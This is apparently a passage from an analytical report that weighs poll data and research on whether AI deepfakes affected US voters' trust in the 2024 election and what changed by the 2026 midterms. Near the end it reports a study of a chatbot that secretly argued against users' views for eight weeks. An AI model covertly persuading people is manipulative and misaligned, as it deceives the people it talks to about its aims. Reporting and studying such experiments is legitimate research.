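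Ninety-nine percent of voters in both parties said that voting had gone mostly well, so their own experience at the polls doesn't explain the change. Lawless and Freedman conclude that the result and the national debate about elections mattered more than anything that happened at polling places. Republicans also became less worried about democracy in general. The share who said it was "under attack" fell from 53% to 26%, while the share of Democrats who said so barely changed.

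YouGov's *Election Reaction* (2024) surveyed 1,144 adult citizens three to five days after the vote. It found that 55% thought democracy was working very or somewhat well in the United States, and 44% thought it was not. Because the survey measured opinion only once, after the election, it can't show how much the result had changed people's minds.

Swings this large would hide any modest effect of AI. Suppose deepfakes had lowered everyone's confidence by three points. Republican confidence would then have risen to 95% instead of 98%, and Democratic confidence would have fallen to 66% instead of 69%. No one could tell from the survey whether this had happened or deepfakes had had no effect. The total alone is even more misleading, because overall confidence rose by 19 points in the first presidential election with widespread generative AI, though hardly anyone would credit AI for the increase.

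Trust didn't clearly fall during the campaign either, at least among Latinos. DDIA found that trust in secretaries of state rose from 41% to 44% between the spring and September, and trust in election administrators rose from 43% to 47%. DDIA's description of its method doesn't give a sample size. With weights like those in YouGov's March survey, each wave would have needed about 2,100 respondents to rule out chance as the cause of a four-point rise. Even if the increase was real, trust might have risen further without AI-made content.

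To isolate the effect of AI on trust in elections, researchers would need to compare people who had seen political deepfakes with otherwise similar people who hadn't. Polls that ask people what they have seen can't reliably separate the two groups. An experiment could show deepfakes to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then ask everyone how much they trust elections. But it would measure the effect of a few fakes seen in a survey, which may differ from the effect of seeing them over months of campaigning.

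## After the vote: what Americans said decided it, and what AI did

Six days after the election, YouGov began asking 1,143 adult citizens how important each of 26 events had been to the outcome. It then asked people who thought at least one event had mattered to pick the most important. Inflation led on both questions by a wide margin. None of the 26 items mentioned AI, deepfakes or misinformation. The table shows eight of the items.

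| Event | Very important | Very or somewhat important | Picked as most important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the economy | 73% | 89% | 42% |
| The situation at the Mexican border | 61% | 83% | 12% |
| Biden's age and mental state | 59% | 79% | 3% |
| The Biden–Trump debate | 47% | 71% | 2% |
| Media coverage of the election | 35% | 67% | 6% |
| Elon Musk's fundraising for Trump | 34% | 63% | 4% |
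| The Republican primary debates | 20% | 45% | Under 0.5% |
| Taylor Swift's endorsement of Harris | 9% | 22% | Under 0.5% |

YouGov didn't define the item on media coverage, so respondents may not have had deepfakes in mind. Some may have been thinking of false stories on social media, and others of newspapers they considered too kind or too hostile to Trump. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call coverage very important (43% to 32%), and 4% of Democrats said it was not at all important, compared with 18% of Republicans.

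Swift's endorsement had the closest connection to AI. In August 2024, Trump shared fake AI images of her and her fans supporting him. When Swift endorsed Harris in September, she wrote that the images had persuaded her to state her real choice publicly. Her endorsement came last on YouGov's list, and 47% of people said it was not at all important. But they were rating the endorsement, and many may not have known about the images behind it.

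### What a closed list can show

AI is absent from the results because YouGov left it off the list of answers, which had no "other" option for people who thought deepfakes had mattered. So the results can't show how people would have ranked AI. An open question, which lets people answer in their own words, would have shown how many thought of it without a prompt.

Adding AI to the list would have had the opposite problem of overstating its importance, because people tend to call things important when a pollster names them. Trump skipped every Republican primary debate, yet 45% of respondents said those debates were at least somewhat important to the outcome. Only three of the 26 items scored below 40% on this measure. If 40% had said the same of deepfakes, that would have been a low score for this list, though headlines could have made it sound alarming.

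Even a well-designed question would have measured only opinions about what influenced the vote. Few people know what changed other voters' minds, and someone fooled by a deepfake wouldn't name it as an influence.

The items on the list also partly overlap with misinformation. In a survey of 1,144 adult citizens on 8–10 November, YouGov found that 49% thought it was definitely or probably true that US inflation was at its highest point in history. It was 2.6% that October, down from 9.1% in June 2022. Prices had risen steeply under Biden, so voters didn't need a false belief to be angry about them, but inflation and misinformation can both contribute to the same vote. The survey gives no evidence that AI was the source of the error.

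### The question that is missing

YouGov appears to have published no question on whether AI affected the 2024 result. Its survey of 8–10 November has 32 published questions, on subjects from tariffs to dictatorship, but none on AI. Yahoo News' *Yahoo! News Survey* (2024), which YouGov conducted among 1,612 adults on 14–18 November, includes no AI questions among its 44. Later that month, The Economist/YouGov (2024) asked whether people had used an AI chatbot for relationship advice (9% had) or therapy (8%).

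A question may still exist among that month's Daily Questions or the many questions that YouGov left unpublished.

The Yahoo News survey asked how much voter fraud had occurred, and 13% said enough to influence the outcome, 62% said not enough, and 25% weren't sure. Replacing "voter fraud" with "deepfakes" in that question would have shown how many Americans believed AI had influenced the outcome.

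The nearest substitute is a YouGov poll from August 2025, nine months after the vote, which asked 1,128 adult citizens what impact AI had had on 17 areas of life. For "Democracy in the U.S.," 41% said the impact had been negative, 10% said positive, 26% saw no real impact and 23% didn't know. More people saw a negative impact on job security (58%) and on news and the media (49%).

This question didn't mention the election, and people had seen nine more months of AI-made content by then. It also can't be compared directly with the March 2024 question, in which half of respondents said AI had had a negative effect on politics. The later question was about democracy rather than politics, and it explicitly included "no real impact" as an answer.

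### Worry after the election

If Americans had decided that the fears about deepfakes were exaggerated, their worry should have fallen after the vote. YouGov's survey of 5–7 March 2025 allows a partial test. YouGov asked 1,132 adult citizens about the same 15 dangers of AI as in its August 2023 poll, but didn't repeat the March 2024 question about politics.

| Very concerned about | August 2023 | March 2025 |
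|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 60% | 58% |
| Political propaganda | 55% | 52% |
| Erosion of privacy | 54% | 53% |
| Manipulation of human behavior | 53% | 48% |

Deepfakes still topped the list, and another 27% were somewhat concerned about them. All four figures fell by less than five and a half points, which could easily be due to chance if the 2023 weights were about as uneven as those in 2025. Because the same people answered all four questions, one slightly less anxious sample could have produced every decline.

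The result rules out a large drop in worry but not a modest one. For deepfakes, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four. The question also covered all deepfakes, including those used for fraud or harassment, so people could have found the election reassuring and stayed just as worried overall.

A YouGov report on AI in the media, published in February 2025, found that 61% of Americans were concerned about the use of generative AI for misinformation and deepfakes, rising to 69% among baby boomers and Generation X. This isn't comparable to the 60% in August 2023, which counted only people who were *very* concerned. In March 2025, 85% were at least somewhat concerned about deepfakes, so the 61% must be largely due to how YouGov asked the question. The press release gives neither the wording nor the sample size.

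In January 2026, YouGov asked what AI tools should be allowed to do. Its *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) reports that 63% of adult citizens thought publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to generate realistic images of public figures, while 18% thought they should. Opposition was similar among Democrats (65%) and Republicans (67%). More people (73%) opposed letting AI tools recommend how people should vote.

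The question about images did not mention deception, so a ban worded that way would also cover obvious satire. It also appeared in a list with sexual images of children and instructions for making weapons, which may have made people more likely to support a ban. Still, the responses give no sign that Americans had become less concerned about political deepfakes.

Support for regulating AI in general rose after the election. It had fallen to 67% in March 2024, but rose to 71% a year later and 75% in YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April. The eight-point rise over two years is larger than chance would usually produce. Over the same period, the share who trusted AI to provide accurate information went from 43% to 47%, which could be due to chance. Support for regulation therefore seems to have grown without any loss of trust in AI's accuracy.

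### What AI did in 2024

Researchers who looked for AI's effect on the 2024 elections mostly found less than people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. They asked what each creator had used AI for and what similar content would have cost without it.

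Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. They argued that the deceptive half would have been cheap to produce without AI. A human impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, and anyone can put a false caption on an old photo. They concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, because people readily accept crude fakes that support what they already believe.

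The 78 cases are not a random sample, since *Wired* could include only those that somebody had noticed. Counting cases also gives a fake that reached millions of people the same weight as one that reached hundreds. And besides making fakes cheaper, AI makes them easier to produce, so someone who would never have hired an impersonator might make a voice clone in an evening.

The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people to judge information, catalogued false claims about the 2024 election and found that only about 6% involved generative AI. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, also concluded after the vote that the expected wave of AI-made misinformation had not arrived and that older methods had dominated. One of the best-known falsehoods of the campaign, that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, began as a local rumor, and Trump repeated it in a televised debate.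 People made AI images of Trump with cats and ducks to go with the story, but the story didn't depend on them. Just after the election, YouGov found that 24% of adult citizens thought the claim was definitely or probably true.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, explain in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) why cheaper and better fakes might change little. Voters have limited attention, so producing more false content doesn't mean they see more of it. People who seek out falsehoods already had plenty before generative AI. And most voters have loyalties and interests that a video is unlikely to overcome, which is why ordinary campaign advertising has small effects in presidential elections.

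The Yahoo News survey fits this last point. Seventy percent of voters said they had chosen their candidate before September, and only 6% said they had decided in the final week, when there would be the least time to correct a deepfake. People can misremember when they made up their minds, but there seem to have been few undecided voters left for a last-minute fake to persuade.

### Effects that would be hard to see

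An effect too small for any of these methods to detect could still have decided the election. Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by a combined 230,000 votes or so, out of roughly 16 million. Harris would have won the presidency if about 115,000 people, spread across the three states in the right proportions, had voted for her instead of him. That is 0.7% of the voters there, or eight people in a survey the size of YouGov's.

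This doesn't make it likely that deepfakes decided the election. They would have had to change that many votes on balance, and fakes targeted both candidates, so their effects would partly cancel out. No one has produced evidence of a shift of this size. But the studies give much stronger support to the claim that AI played a small part in the misinformation of 2024 than to the claim that it changed no outcome anywhere.

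Some uses of AI are also hard to detect. Reporters learned of the fake Biden call because it went to thousands of people and imitated the president. A cloned voice in a private message to a few hundred voters might never reach a fact-checker. No one can reliably tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a false post, so the 6% figure probably misses some text made with AI.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, argues that the main harm was to people's trust in what is real, and that a focus on fakes misses it. Low counts of deepfakes don't rebut this, because they leave out false claims that real material is fake, such as Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd.

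It is harder to say how large this harm was. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford says AI is worsening an existing loss of faith in institutions. That is plausible, but the polls can't separate AI's contribution from the older decline.

### The 2026 midterms

The 2024 campaign was a poor test of AI in political advertising because campaigns had hardly begun to use it. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) puts spending on such ads in the midterms at over 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90% of the 2026 ads.

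The main reasons seem to have been cost and speed. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, and the party's Senate campaign committee used them against several Democrats. Many AI ads only replaced stock footage, so the $187 million includes more than spending on deepfakes. But Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes attack ads showing candidates in compromising situations that never happened. Most of the political fakes people noticed in 2024 came from social media users, but by 2026 official campaigns were paying to show fakes to voters.

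Spending on the ads doesn't show that they worked. Some campaign operatives told Axios that deepfakes were risky because most voters could now tell what was real, though detection tests suggest otherwise. If Simon and Altay are right about the limits of persuasion, AI may have made advertising cheaper without making it more effective.

The stronger evidence of a change since 2024 concerns chatbots. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a study of 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had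 moved by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

Most pollsters in 2024 asked about deepfakes, which give people false evidence. These results point to a different danger, that a chatbot can answer a particular person's objections one by one. But people have to be willing to talk to it, and an opinion on an economic policy is probably easier to change than a vote for president. Chatbots had little chance to persuade voters in 2024, since nearly three-quarters of registered voters said after the election that they had never used AI tools for information about it.

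YouGov does not appear to have published a follow-up question about AI's role in the 2026 midterms. Polls by other organizations before the vote found that many Americans were worried. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll of 1,036 adults that summer, 47% were more concerned than excited about how AI will affect the way they get information, and 11% were more excited.
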